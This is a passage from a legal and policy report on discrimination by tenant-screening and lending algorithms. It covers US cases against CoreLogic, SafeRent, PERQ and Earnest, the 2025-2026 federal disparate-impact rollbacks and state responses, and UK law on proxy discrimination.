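- They relied on the "cat's paw" theory from employment law, under which an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor manipulates someone else into firing a worker. The judges held that this covers only a decision-maker who acts as a "mere conduit", and that the screening policies here were WinnResidential's own.

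The third answer is factual and seems hard to dispute. The second is the most debatable, because a landlord can reject people over unproven charges in one click only if the vendor sells a product with that option, and HUD had just warned that such exclusions were hard to justify. The court reasoned that the landlord still had to choose the option.

The fourth objection had more support than the outcome suggests. WinnResidential told the state commission that it didn't know the facts behind its criminal background findings and trusted CoreLogic's results, which is consistent with its being a conduit. But its senior managers could have looked at the record, and the filter found the charge only because WinnResidential had set it to search for such charges.

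The Center's own claim failed because it lacked standing, the legal right to bring a case. It had argued that fighting CrimSAFE diverted its resources from other work, an argument courts had long accepted. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that an organisation can't create standing by spending money to oppose something. Groups can still rely on an older precedent if the defendant directly disrupts their services, for example by giving housing counsellors false information about vacancies. But the judges saw the Center as mainly an advocacy and education organisation. Five months after the hearing, the Center asked to withdraw its claims, but the judges refused and ruled against it.

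The Arroyos are Latino, so only the Center had sued on behalf of Black applicants, and that claim ended with the Center's part in the case. The court stopped at causation and never decided whether the settings fell more heavily on Latino applicants, or whether WinnResidential had a good reason for them. It therefore did not address whether criminal records act as a proxy for race.

If fair-housing groups can't sue, individual applicants have to, and they often don't know what a landlord's software found. It took Carmen Arroyo eight months and a nonprofit's help to learn this. The trial judge awarded $1,000 and punitive damages under the Fair Credit Reporting Act for the period when CoreLogic demanded a power of attorney, but the Second Circuit also reversed that award because she had never sent a valid certificate.

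### A score that the vendor builds

In 2022, Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, two Black women with housing vouchers, sued SafeRent in Massachusetts on behalf of other voucher holders, together with a community agency that helps low-income people find homes. Louis also sued Metropolitan, the company that had refused her. Their case came up earlier as an example of a score that measures the wrong debts. Louis's voucher paid about 69% of her rent, so on a rent of $2,000 she would have owed the landlord only about $620. Douglas's paid about 57%.

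*Louis v. SafeRent* was a private class action, and the United States was never a party. According to the Justice Department's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, the government filed a statement of interest in January 2023 explaining how it thought the court should apply the Fair Housing Act to screening companies.

According to the complaint, the SafeRent Score runs from 200 to 800 and combines credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment performance and eviction history. It doesn't account for housing vouchers. Landlords choose the minimum score, but SafeRent doesn't disclose the weights or let landlords change them. Metropolitan told Louis that it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. She moved to a less desirable area, where she paid $200 a month more. Douglas, who had applied to a different landlord, appealed with an advocacy group's help and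 got her apartment.

On July 26, 2023, six days after the CrimSAFE trial ruling, the judge in Massachusetts let the discrimination claims go ahead (Kelley, 2023, *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*). At this stage, Kelley had to assume that the factual allegations were true. SafeRent argued that it didn't make housing decisions. Kelley replied that the Act concerns the results of an action, and that, as alleged, SafeRent effectively controlled the decision because it alone controlled the calculation.

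SafeRent also objected that the complaint had no statistics on applicants who had been refused. The plaintiffs had instead offered national figures on the racial gap in credit scores, and Kelley accepted these for the time being. She reasoned that if a low credit score makes rejection more likely, and some groups have lower scores, a policy that relies on scores will predictably reject more people from those groups. She declined to penalise the plaintiffs for not knowing weights that SafeRent kept secret. She also considered it irrelevant that SafeRent hadn't created the underlying inequality, since it had chosen to rely on it.

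This inference is reasonable early in a case, but it might not have held up at trial. Every member of the proposed classes had a voucher, and the racial gap in credit scores could be much smaller among voucher holders than among consumers in general. The state claim avoided this problem. Massachusetts forbids discrimination against people because they receive rental assistance, so the plaintiffs could argue that ignoring the voucher harmed voucher holders of any race.

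SafeRent settled before any court tested the evidence. It agreed to pay up to $2.275 million, with $1.175 million for class members and the costs of running the settlement, and up to $1.1 million for lawyers' fees. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) made the settlement final on November 20, 2024. The settlement covers voucher holders in Massachusetts whom landlords refused because of a SafeRent Score, going back to May 2021, or to May 2020 for Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, and the order bars anyone from treating the settlement as an admission of fault.

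The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) also limits, for five years, how SafeRent sells its scores. For the "affordable" version, SafeRent may give landlords only the underlying records, without a score or an accept/decline recommendation. For the "market" and "no-credit" versions, landlords must certify that an applicant isn't using a voucher before they receive a score or recommendation. These limits also apply outside Massachusetts and should expire by about spring 2030.

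There are two exceptions. SafeRent may score voucher holders again if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another body that both sides accept, finds the score valid for them, which is a sensible condition because validity for voucher holders was the disputed point. The second exception is larger. SafeRent may still pass on an ordinary credit score from another company, such as a FICO score, as long as it identifies the source. That score doesn't count the voucher either, so a landlord determined to reject voucher holders for old debts can still do so, but can no longer cite a SafeRent recommendation.

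### Can the two outcomes be reconciled?

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
|---|---|---|
| What counts against an applicant | The landlord chooses offences and years | The vendor chooses the inputs and weights |
| What the landlord can change | Every box in the grid | The pass mark |
| What the landlord knows about the rule | All of it | Little beyond the list of inputs |
| Stage at which the court ruled | After a trial and an appeal | Before any evidence |
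| Result | The vendor won | The vendor settled without admitting fault |

Part of the difference is procedural. On a motion to dismiss, a court decides whether the plaintiffs' allegations would violate the law if true, while a trial determines whether they are true. The CrimSAFE plaintiffs had also survived a motion to dismiss, in 2019, and Kelley drew heavily on that ruling. She noted that the later trial decision came after both sides had gathered evidence and concerned a different product. The SafeRent case may therefore show only how such a suit fares at an early stage.

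The Second Circuit stressed that CoreLogic did not create the policies that excluded Arroyo. That would be hard to say of a score whose formula the landlord can't see. A landlord who sets a minimum score of 500 has not chosen to count medical debts or ignore housing vouchers. If those choices exclude more Black applicants, the vendor seems the natural party to hold responsible.

I don't think this fully settles the matter, though.

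A landlord who buys the SafeRent Score still sets the passing score and makes the final decision, and the Second Circuit treated decisions like those as breaking the causal link between the vendor and the refusal. Applied strictly, its first-step rule would protect companies that make scores as well as those that make filters. The rule doesn't bind courts in Massachusetts, which is in a different federal circuit, but a court there could adopt it.

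Much would then depend on whether the landlord exercised judgement. Metropolitan said it couldn't override the score, which sounds like the "mere conduit" the Second Circuit described, whereas Douglas's landlord did override it. The same score could therefore be the legal cause of one woman's rejection but not the other's. Some landlords in TechEquity's survey followed the recommendation and others reviewed it individually, so a vendor's liability might vary from client to client.

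The Second Circuit's reasoning also gives vendors a reason to leave choices to their clients. A vendor that offers a grid with 144 boxes is safer from liability than one that builds a sensible rule and applies it for every client. The vendor's position is less clear when a client keeps the default settings, because WinnResidential had configured its own. The training slide about "high declines" suggests that a landlord who kept the defaults would have rejected more people, and those criteria would have come from CoreLogic.

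Applicants can still sue the landlord, and the Arroyos received $50,000 that way, but one landlord seldom has enough applicants to prove a disparity. CrimSAFE flagged 2.2% of WinnResidential's applicants in 2018, or 762 people. At that rate, it would flag four or five people a year for a landlord with 200 applicants, too few to compare by race. The vendor has records from all its clients, which provide a larger sample. A remedy against the vendor also reaches all those clients at once, instead of changing only WinnResidential's settings.

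### Refusing vouchers at the first enquiry

Some landlords turn voucher holders away before any screening. Elizabeth Richardson, a Black voucher holder, tried to rent at an apartment complex in Wheeling, near Chicago. In September 2023 she and Open Communities, a local fair-housing group, sued the complex's operator, Harbor Group, and PERQ, which supplies leasing chatbots. Open Communities alleged that the chatbot posed as a leasing assistant, detected people with vouchers and told them about a blanket ban. If so, the chatbot applied a knock-out rule to people who had not yet applied for housing.

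Federal law doesn't specifically protect voucher holders, so the plaintiffs tied the ban to race. The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023) reports the group's figure that 78% of voucher recipients in Illinois are Black. Measuring the disparity requires comparing that figure with the share of Black people among renters without vouchers, though the gap is likely to be large. The landlord-ledger evidence also makes the ban hard to defend as a way to avoid unpaid rent.

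The parties settled before any ruling on whether PERQ could be liable. The defendants agreed not to refuse people solely because of their source of income, and Open Communities will monitor them for two years. PERQ promised not to supply bots that violate the Fair Housing Act by automatically denying housing to voucher applicants, according to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*. Nobody admitted wrongdoing, and the parties kept any payment confidential. Under the Second Circuit's reasoning, PERQ might have been more exposed than CoreLogic because its product alledgedly delivered the refusal itself, though PERQ could have responded that Harbor Group was responsible for the ban.

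Similar allegations can arise without a chatbot. Han (2026), in *Greystar faces 114 housing voucher discrimination complaints*, reported in July that the Housing Rights Initiative had filed 114 administrative complaints against properties run by Greystar, a large apartment manager, in six states and Washington, D.C. Based on undercover calls made since October 2025, the group alleges that the properties refused vouchers. The complaints are only allegations, and the refusal rate can't be calculated without the total number of calls. But test calls can catch refusals that leave no screening report, and repeated refusals across many properties would be hard to blame on one badly trained agent.

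A settlement with a landlord can control screening criteria more directly than the SafeRent settlement did. *Past Cases*, from Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represented the plaintiffs against both CoreLogic and SafeRent, describes an agreement with AIR, which rents out apartments in Washington, D.C. AIR may not reject people for criminal records more than seven years old, for evictions more than three years old or for using a voucher. It must ask about vouchers before running credit checks, and it may not consider the credit scores of people with housing subsidies, a practice D.C. law already forbids. This restricts the use of ordinary credit scores, which the SafeRent agreement did not do, but only for one landlord's applicants.

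### Suits about inaccurate reports

Many suits against screening companies concern errors rather than discrimination. *Memorandum Opinion and Order*, from a case before the federal judge Tharp, for example, concerns Adana Finch's suit against CoreLogic SafeRent for spreading inaccurate information about her. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires these companies to follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible and to let people dispute mistakes. A plaintiff suing under the Act doesn't need to belong to a protected group or produce any statistics about one.

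Suits over reporting errors could reduce the harm from mismatched surnames, but they wouldn't have helped Mikhail Arroyo, because the charge against him was real and still pending when CrimSAFE found it, and the law allowed CoreLogic to report it. Louis and Douglas complained that SafeRent gave weight to the wrong facts, not that its facts were inaccurate.

A newer case combines the two kinds of complaint. In October 2024 the National Association of Consumer Advocates (NACA) sued RentGrow, a screening company whose clients include the D.C. Housing Authority, under D.C.'s consumer protection law. It alleged that RentGrow sold inaccurate and biased reports while presenting them as reliable. In its motion to dismiss, RentGrow (2025) argued, much as CoreLogic had, that the housing authority set the criteria and that RentGrow played no part in tenancy decisions. It added that renters buy nothing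 from RentGrow, and that NACA had not identified any inaccurate report or harmed renter.

The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant RentGrow, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (November 21, 2025) let NACA's case against RentGrow proceed. The court held that D.C. consumer law covers companies that supply services "directly or indirectly", so it didn't matter that RentGrow's customers were landlords. It left a jury to decide whether RentGrow had misled landlords about the quality of its reports. It also held that NACA had standing, because D.C. law lets public interest groups sue on behalf of consumers. A federal judge had earlier sent the case back to Superior Court because NACA, by its own account, lacked standing in federal court.

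This route avoids both obstacles that defeated the CrimSAFE plaintiffs, since a misrepresentation claim doesn't depend on who caused a refusal, but it may never address discrimination. NACA confirmed that it was not suing under the city's human rights law, and the part of the order upholding its claim concerns statements about accuracy and quality. *Judge Says DC Consumer Protection Law May Hold Tenant Screening Company Liable*, an account by the privacy group EPIC, presents the order as a major step for consumers and notes that the court dismissed RentGrow's parent company, Yardi, on jurisdictional grounds. In December 2025 RentGrow (2025) filed an answer denying liability.

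## US cases against lenders and the 2025-2026 federal rule changes

Massachusetts has used a consumer-protection law, similar to the one that allowed the RentGrow suit to proceed, against a lender's scoring model. In July 2025 its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans. The allegations come from the attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, an agreement that Earnest signed instead of going to court. Earnest denied the allegations, and no judge examined the evidence.

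### A college's default rate as a signal

Earnest first applied knock-out rules, then gave the remaining applicants a score used to recommend whether to lend and at what interest rate. The state calls the scoring models artificial intelligence, but its definition covers any algorithm that automates underwriting. The original refinancing model was a simple scorecard for which staff chose the variables and weights they expected to predict default.

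One of these variables was the cohort default rate, which the US Department of Education calculates for each college from its former students' defaults on federal loans. The state alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than White applicants to lose points because of it, which affected both approvals and loan terms.

The settlement includes no explanation, but the arithmetic resembles that of the flagged postcode. Suppose that colleges P and Q each have 1,000 former students with loans, and that at both colleges 5% of graduates and 20% of those who left without a degree default. P has 800 graduates and Q has 400, so P's default rate is 8% and Q's is 14%. A lender that refinances only graduates' loans should treat the two colleges alike, but a model that uses the college's default rate lowers the score of everyone from Q. If Black students are 10% of P's graduates and 40%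 of Q's, the model lowers the scores of two-thirds of Black graduates and a quarter of other graduates.

Real default rates probably give some information about graduates, because colleges differ in their graduates' earnings and family wealth. Those differences also correlate with race, as overdue bills did in the credit records described earlier. A college with many Black students will therefore tend to have a higher default rate even if it serves them as well as any other college.

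Under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, the college's rate would be a racial proxy if it predicted default less well among applicants of the same race than among applicants overall. The settlement contains no such test, and the state alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact. The allegation is therefore about unequal effects. If that claim had gone to trial, Earnest could have argued that the rate predicted repayment, with its own loan records as the obvious evidence.

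The immigration rule was more directly connected to a protected trait. Until June 30, 2023, Earnest automatically refused any non-citizen without a green card (permanent residence), before assessing whether the person could repay. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) protects national origin but not immigration status, and the state alleged that the rule risked discrimination by national origin. Federal credit rules let lenders consider immigration status because someone with a short visa may be harder to collect from, but Earnest's rule refused applicants without green cards regardless of how long their visas had left.

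Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could also override the model, using a five-page list of factors with no policy on how to weigh them. They could, for example, offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm. The state alleged that Earnest then designed a later model partly to reproduce these decisions. If so, that model could have kept applying the underwriters' preferences after they lost their discretion.

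### What Earnest must stop and what it must test

Under its settlement with Massachusetts, Earnest may not use the cohort default rate or a college's ranking in any model, bring back the green-card rule, or ask applicants for access to their social media accounts. Earnest had already dropped the default rate in September 2017 and the green-card rule in June 2023, although the state said in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) that the company would "discontinue" both. The ban on college rankings goes further than the allegations, since the state alleged a racial disparity only from the default rate.

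Earnest can still use other inputs that correlate with which college someone attended, so the testing requirements probably matter more than the bans. It must test its models and knock-out rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. It must keep a record of every model, including its training data and parameters. For each application, it must record the inputs, prediction, decision and price, as well as any later missed payments. An analyst could use these records to check whether a suspected proxy predicts repayment, but only among applicants Earnest accepted.

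The settlement sets no limit on how large a disparity can be and no method for measuring one. It also doesn't require Earnest to search for a less discriminatory alternative. The thresholds for such a search became the central question in a separate monitorship of the lender Upstart. Earnest must report to the state on its compliance, first after a review and then annually for three years, so the state can object if the tests are weak, but the company still has considerable discretion over what counts as a test.

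Some of the allegations concern the reasons Earnest gave to people it refused. Staff allegedly picked a reason from a drop-down menu that at times left out educational variables, so an applicant marked down for her college could have been given a different reason. Earnest must now check that each reason is accurate and use models that people can interpret. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem with the reasons that language models gave.

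The $2.5 million went to the state, and the attorney general decides how to use it. She may give some of it to borrowers, but the settlement does not set aside a fixed sum for people Earnest refused or overcharged.

### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, several customers complained that the Apple Card, issued by Goldman Sachs, had given husbands much higher credit limits than their wives, although the couples shared their finances. The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers. In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department said it had found no unlawful discrimination against women, either intentional or by effect. Men and women with similar credit characteristics had similar outcomes. Spouses who share a bank account can still have different credit histories, which helps explain the complaints.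 The department did criticise the card's customer service and lack of transparency.

The finding rests on much more data than Massachusetts published about Earnest, and the regulator had no settlement to negotiate. But the finding is narrower, because controlling for credit characteristics hides any disparity they cause, as controlling for a credit score does. If married women more often have thin credit files because the household's loans are in their husbands' names, the comparison removes the effect of those files before measuring the gap.

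The same method could have missed the disparity that Massachusetts alleged. An analyst who counted a college's default rate as a credit characteristic would compare Black and White applicants from colleges with similar rates, and might find no difference. One could reasonably treat that rate differently from an applicant's own missed payment, though, because it describes what other people did.

### Federal agencies abandon the effects test

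On April 23, 2025, less than three months before the Earnest settlement, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and told agencies to review the rules that impose it. According to the order's reasoning, which HUD quotes, the law should guarantee equal opportunity, not equal outcomes, and disparate impact creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" whenever outcomes differ, even if nobody intended to discriminate.

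That description doesn't fit the record in housing and credit very well. The three-step test requires much more than a difference in outcomes, and Carmen Arroyo lost at its first step. The order's supporters have a better argument about what firms do to avoid being sued, and the mortgage industry has since made that argument in court in New Jersey.

HUD changed its priorities first, with a September 2025 memorandum that put claims of intentional discrimination ahead of disparate impact claims, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. On November 25, it substantially changed its instructions to public housing authorities on criminal screening.

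On December 9, 2025, the Justice Department repealed the disparate impact provisions in its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The direct effect on applicants for homes and loans is small, because the department's rules cover bodies that it funds, such as police forces and courts, and a 2001 Supreme Court decision had already barred private plaintiffs from suing over Title VI disparate impact rules. But the repeal gave other departments a model. The Transportation Department rescinded its own provisions in June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported, and the Education Department did the same in July, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

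HUD adopted its disparate impact regulation under the Fair Housing Act in 2013 and rewrote it in 2020, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked the new version before it took effect, and HUD restored the 2013 version in 2023. Another federal court upheld the restored rule in September 2023, and the case went to appeal. In August 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026), HUD sent the White House budget office a draft final rule on disparate impact, which suggests that it first meant to skip public comment. Instead, on January 14, 2026, it published a proposal to remove the regulation and allowed 30 days for comments, half its usual minimum. The removal was still a proposal in August 2026.

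HUD gave three main reasons besides the executive order. Case law keeps developing, so the regulation no longer describes it accurately. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright* (2024). And HUD wants to cut unnecessary regulation. HUD also said that the deletion would not affect anyone's rights or obligations, since courts would decide what the Act requires.

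HUD is right that *Inclusive Communities* would remain the law. But HUD's regulation sets out who has to prove what in one place, where a small landlord or a tenant's lawyer can look it up. Without the regulation, the burdens of proof could differ between federal circuits, as the rules on causation may already.

### The dispute over credit

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further than HUD. Its rule of April 22, 2026 amended Regulation B, which implements ECOA, and took effect on July 21. From 1977 until then, the regulation said that Congress intended an effects test for credit. It now says that ECOA doesn't provide for one, and it treats a neutral criterion as unlawful only if it is a deliberate proxy.

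The new rule would make the allegation about Earnest's default-rate variable very hard to bring under federal credit law. The state alleged that the variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, not that staff had chosen it for that purpose. Earnest would have had to justify that effect under the old rule, but under the new one, using the variable is lawful unless someone finds evidence of intent to discriminate.

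The bureau's main argument is that ECOA's wording, unlike that of some other anti-discrimination laws, doesn't provide for effects claims, according to WBK's *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. The bureau decided that matching the statute mattered more than the interests of people who had relied on the old rule. *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), from the consumer finance industry blog Consumer Finance Monitor, calls the change disciplined and says it matters most for lenders that use algorithms.

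One critic, NCLC, replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and that the same phrase appears in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that created the effects test. Senate and House reports from the 1970s said Congress wanted the same test for credit. Congress has amended the Act several times since without removing the test, and eight federal agencies agreed in 1994 that the Act allows claims based on it.

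The history is the stronger part of that reply. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court looked for statutory wording that refers to the consequences of an action and not only to a person's state of mind. The Fair Housing Act has such wording in its ban on making a home "unavailable". ECOA has nothing as clear, since "on the basis of" could easily describe a motive. But the Court also considered the statute's purpose and the fact that Congress had left a settled interpretation alone, both of which help the critics. A court that gives little weight to committee reports would probably side with the bureau.

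HUD cited *Loper Bright* as a reason to leave disparate impact to the courts. But under the same decision, judges owe no deference to the bureau's position that ECOA excludes effects claims. NCLC advises consumers' lawyers that they can still bring such claims if they persuade a court to reject that position.

The rule made two other changes. It narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants to statements that a lender knows, or should know, imply worse treatment because of a protected trait. The old ban also covered "acts or practices", such as hiring an all-white workforce to take applications. The rule also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who can join special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to people whom lenders have historically underserved. It leaves in place the duty to give reasons for a refusal, so the state's complaint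 about Earnest's inaccurate explanations would still have a basis in federal law.

The public had 32 days to comment on the proposal. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, said that most opposed the proposal, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and its lawyers sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., in *National Fair Housing Alliance v. CFPB*. They argue that the rule conflicts with the Act, that the bureau neglected the required analysis of costs and effects on small businesses, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. They did not ask the court to block the rule temporarily, so it took effect on schedule.

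The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community development organisations filed a second suit on October 29, 2026, while the first was still pending. The new suit challenges all three changes, according to NCLC's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). NCLC represents the plaintiffs, so it describes the rule as an advocate.

### What remains

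These are the main routes left to an applicant, or to someone acting for applicants, as of late 2026:

| Route | What it covers | Is intent required? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private suit under the Fair Housing Act | Renting, mortgages, loans secured on a home | No | Showing that the defendant's practice directly caused the refusal |
| Private effects claim under ECOA | All credit | Unsettled | A court must reject the bureau's 2026 reading |
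| Disparate treatment, including pretext | Housing and credit | Yes | Finding evidence of motive |
| State anti-discrimination law | Varies by state | Varies | Some states may not accept effects claims |
| State unfair-practices law | Consumer transactions | Not necessarily | Few court rulings on scoring models |

A renter with an old eviction filing or a homeowner seeking a second mortgage can still bring a disparate-impact claim under the Fair Housing Act. The Act doesn't cover a student refinancing a loan, because the loan isn't for a home. Older federal civil rights statutes cover a wider range of contracts but require proof of intentional discrimination.

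The Second Circuit's ruling on standing has already made private enforcement harder for fair-housing groups. HUD also tried to change its grant programme in a way that would have defunded more than 100 of these groups, but a federal judge blocked the plan on August 26, 2026, according to NFHA's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026).

Pretext claims remain available everywhere, but they suit old-fashioned redlining better than scoring models. A lender that picks a postcode to keep out Black borrowers may leave emails about it. A lender that includes a college's default rate in a scorecard usually has an innocent explanation, and if a model was trained on past decisions, it may be that nobody chose a particular weight.

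Massachusetts alleged that Earnest's use of the default-rate variable violated ECOA, and therefore state consumer law, and that it was also an unfair practice in itself. The federal rule undermines the first argument but not the second. The state separately alleged that failing to test the models was unfair. That claim doesn't require proof of an unjustified disparity, and it covers lenders that avoid learning what their models do. But Earnest settled, so no court has decided whether a failure to test is enough to establish liability.

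### The states' response

On September 17, 2026, fourteen state attorneys general jointly responded to the federal changes. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* states that civil rights laws still forbid unjustified disparate impacts, and that neither the president nor an agency can rewrite a statute. It recommends data collection and training to help firms comply. NFHA (2026) praised it as practical help. However, the guidance creates no new rights, and a lender sued under ECOA could reply that the dispute is about what the statute originally meant.

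State legislation and regulation may matter more. NCLC's survey of credit discrimination laws found at least one such law in every state except Mississippi, though not all of them clearly cover discriminatory effects. Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law in May 2026. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may break state law.

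New Jersey, which was not among the fourteen, has gone into the most detail. On December 15, 2025, its civil rights division adopted a rule on disparate impact in housing, home lending and other fields. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on September 3, 2026, according to Romero (2026), *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, which describes the rule as the association presents it. Officials have named credit history, criminal history and minimum-income requirements as practices the rule covers. A challenger can rely on national or census figures and doesn't have to show that the gap is large. In housing and home lending, the business has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative would have worked, as it does under British law.

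The association argues that the safest way for a lender to comply is to consider race, which ECOA and the Fair Housing Act forbid. It also objects to a provision under which an interest in diversity can by itself justify a practice. The concern about race-conscious lending has some merit, because a lender that checks its results by race may be tempted to adjust decisions to even out those results. But the lender can instead change the rule for all applicants, as Earnest did when it dropped the college default rate from its model, which did not require considering any applicant's race.

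The association claims that federal law overrides the rule and that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. No judge had ruled when Romero reported the suit. The constitutional claim is more far-reaching because, if a court held that effects liability itself pushes firms into unconstitutional racial decisions, defendants would raise the same argument against private suits under the Fair Housing Act.

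## UK cases, laws and regulators

British law covers neutral criteria that act as proxies even if nobody meant them to disadvantage a group, whereas the US credit rules that took effect in July 2026 require that intent. British law treats some of these unintended proxies as direct discrimination and others as indirect, depending mainly on how closely they match the protected trait. The outcome of a case often depends on this classification, because a landlord or lender can defend indirect discrimination as proportionate but can almost never justify direct discrimination.

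### When a stand-in counts as the trait itself

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council let people of state pension age swim free. Pension age was then 60 for women and 65 for men, so Mr James had to pay when his wife, who was the same age, did not. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled by a majority that the council had discriminated directly against men, even though it only wanted to help pensioners. In a later Supreme Court judgment, published by Employment Cases Update as *Essop & Ors v UK Border Agency*, Lady Hale wrote that pension age was a proxy for sex because the two corresponded exactly.

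"Exactly" is a little misleading. Plenty of men over 65 swam free, so you couldn't tell a swimmer's sex from a free ticket. But nobody could apply the rule without knowing the swimmer's sex, and between the ages of 60 and 65 only sex determined who paid. The flagged postcode from the earlier example is different, because a lender can apply it without knowing anyone's group, and 30% of group B live elsewhere. Using it would probably be indirect discrimination in Britain, which the lender could try to justify, unless the lender had picked the postcode to keep group B out.

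*Essop* (2017) was about indirect discrimination. Home Office staff had to pass a skills test before promotion to certain grades. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at 40.3% of the rate of white candidates, and candidates aged 35 or over at 37.4% of the rate of younger ones. Nobody knew why. The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove what caused the gap, and that each of them had failed for that same reason. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show that the test put both their group and themselves at a disadvantage, but didn't have to explain why it did. According to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Essop v Home Office*, claimants can now prove the link between a requirement and the disadvantage from correlation alone, although someone who failed for an unrelated reason, such as going to the wrong test centre, would still lose.

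This should help people whom a scoring model has turned down, because they could treat the score as the test without needing to know its weights. But the *Essop* claimants had a comparison of pass rates by ethnicity and age, which their employer had paid a firm of psychologists to make. British law shifts the burden of proof to the defendant only after the claimant has produced facts from which a court could infer discrimination, and a tenant with one refusal and no figures on other applicants may be unable to do that.

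### Can a scoring model discriminate directly?

Most lawyers treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that this is sometimes legally mistaken and undesirable, and they describe two ways an algorithm could discriminate directly.

A lender could use a criterion that amounts to the protected trait, as the council did in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*. For example, its model might read applicants' bank statements and lower the score of anyone who receives Personal Independence Payment, a benefit for people with long-term illnesses or disabilities. Almost everyone it penalised would be disabled. If a court treated the payment as a stand-in for disability, the lender would lose even if recipients defaulted more often. However, many disabled people don't receive the payment, so a court might decide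 that the criterion doesn't match disability closely enough for *James* to apply.

An algorithm could also reproduce human discrimination. British courts can find direct discrimination even when the bias behind a decision was subconscious. Massachusetts alleged that Earnest had designed a model partly to copy its underwriters' past decisions. If a British lender did the same, and its underwriters had unconsciously marked down Black applicants, one could argue that the model's decisions were directly discriminatory. That argument would be harder to make if the lender's current staff did not share the bias and did not know the model had learned it.

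*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) turns the argument about criteria into a two-part test under EU law. The signal must be able to stand in for the trait, and the model must use it that way. A model with enough data to work out applicants' sex would not discriminate directly if its scores didn't depend on that information. Datta and colleagues' definition similarly requires both association and influence. EU rulings no longer bind British courts, but much of the Equality Act comes from EU law, so a judge might still find the reasoning useful.

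In *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, an article on discrimination law in general, Campbell and Smith (2022) draw the line differently. They think direct discrimination happens when someone treats a person badly and regards the person's protected trait as a reason to do so. A lender that doesn't know its model has found a stand-in for disability doesn't regard disability as a reason to refuse anyone, so on this view the discrimination would be indirect. This fits most people's idea of prejudice, but it is hard to reconcile with *James*, because the council didn't regard being male as a reason to charge for swimming.

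Whichever account is right, models probably seldom produce exact proxies. In the earlier example of three weak signals, an applicant with all three had a 98% chance of belonging to group B. A lender that refused everyone with all three could argue that the match was inexact and offer a justification, and its right to do so would depend on the remaining 2%. The argument for direct discrimination would therefore apply to few scoring models, but where it did apply, a lender couldn't defend the model by showing that it predicted well.

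### Benefit income

Shelter used the law on indirect discrimination against letting agents with "No DSS" policies, which are blanket bans on tenants who claim housing benefits. The name refers to a government department that closed in 2001. Several claims settled, and in 2020 a court in York became the first to declare such a ban unlawful. The claimant was a disabled single mother with a job and good references. The letting agents had told her by email that they had refused tenants on Housing Benefit for years.

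Nearly Legal's *Discrimination and ‘No DSS’* (2020) gives the figures the judge relied on. The last two columns below, calculated from those figures, show the share of each group that would still be eligible under a ban.

| Private renters | Claim Housing Benefit | Not excluded by a ban | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single women, compared with single men | 53.1% and 34% | 46.9% and 66% | 0.71 |
| All women, compared with all men | 18.8% and 12.4% | 81.2% and 87.6% | 0.93 |
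| Households on certain disability benefits, compared with others | 44.6% and 15.1% | 55.4% and 84.9% | 0.65 |

The judge compared how often each group claimed the benefit, and women were about 1.5 times as likely as men to claim it whether or not couples were included. The ratio used in the American four-fifths rule depends much more on that choice. It is 0.93 with couples and 0.71 without them, and only the second figure falls below the rule's threshold of 0.8. British law has no such threshold, and the test is whether a rule puts a group at a "particular disadvantage". The figures also cover only people who were renting privately, so they leave out anyone the bans had kept out altogether.

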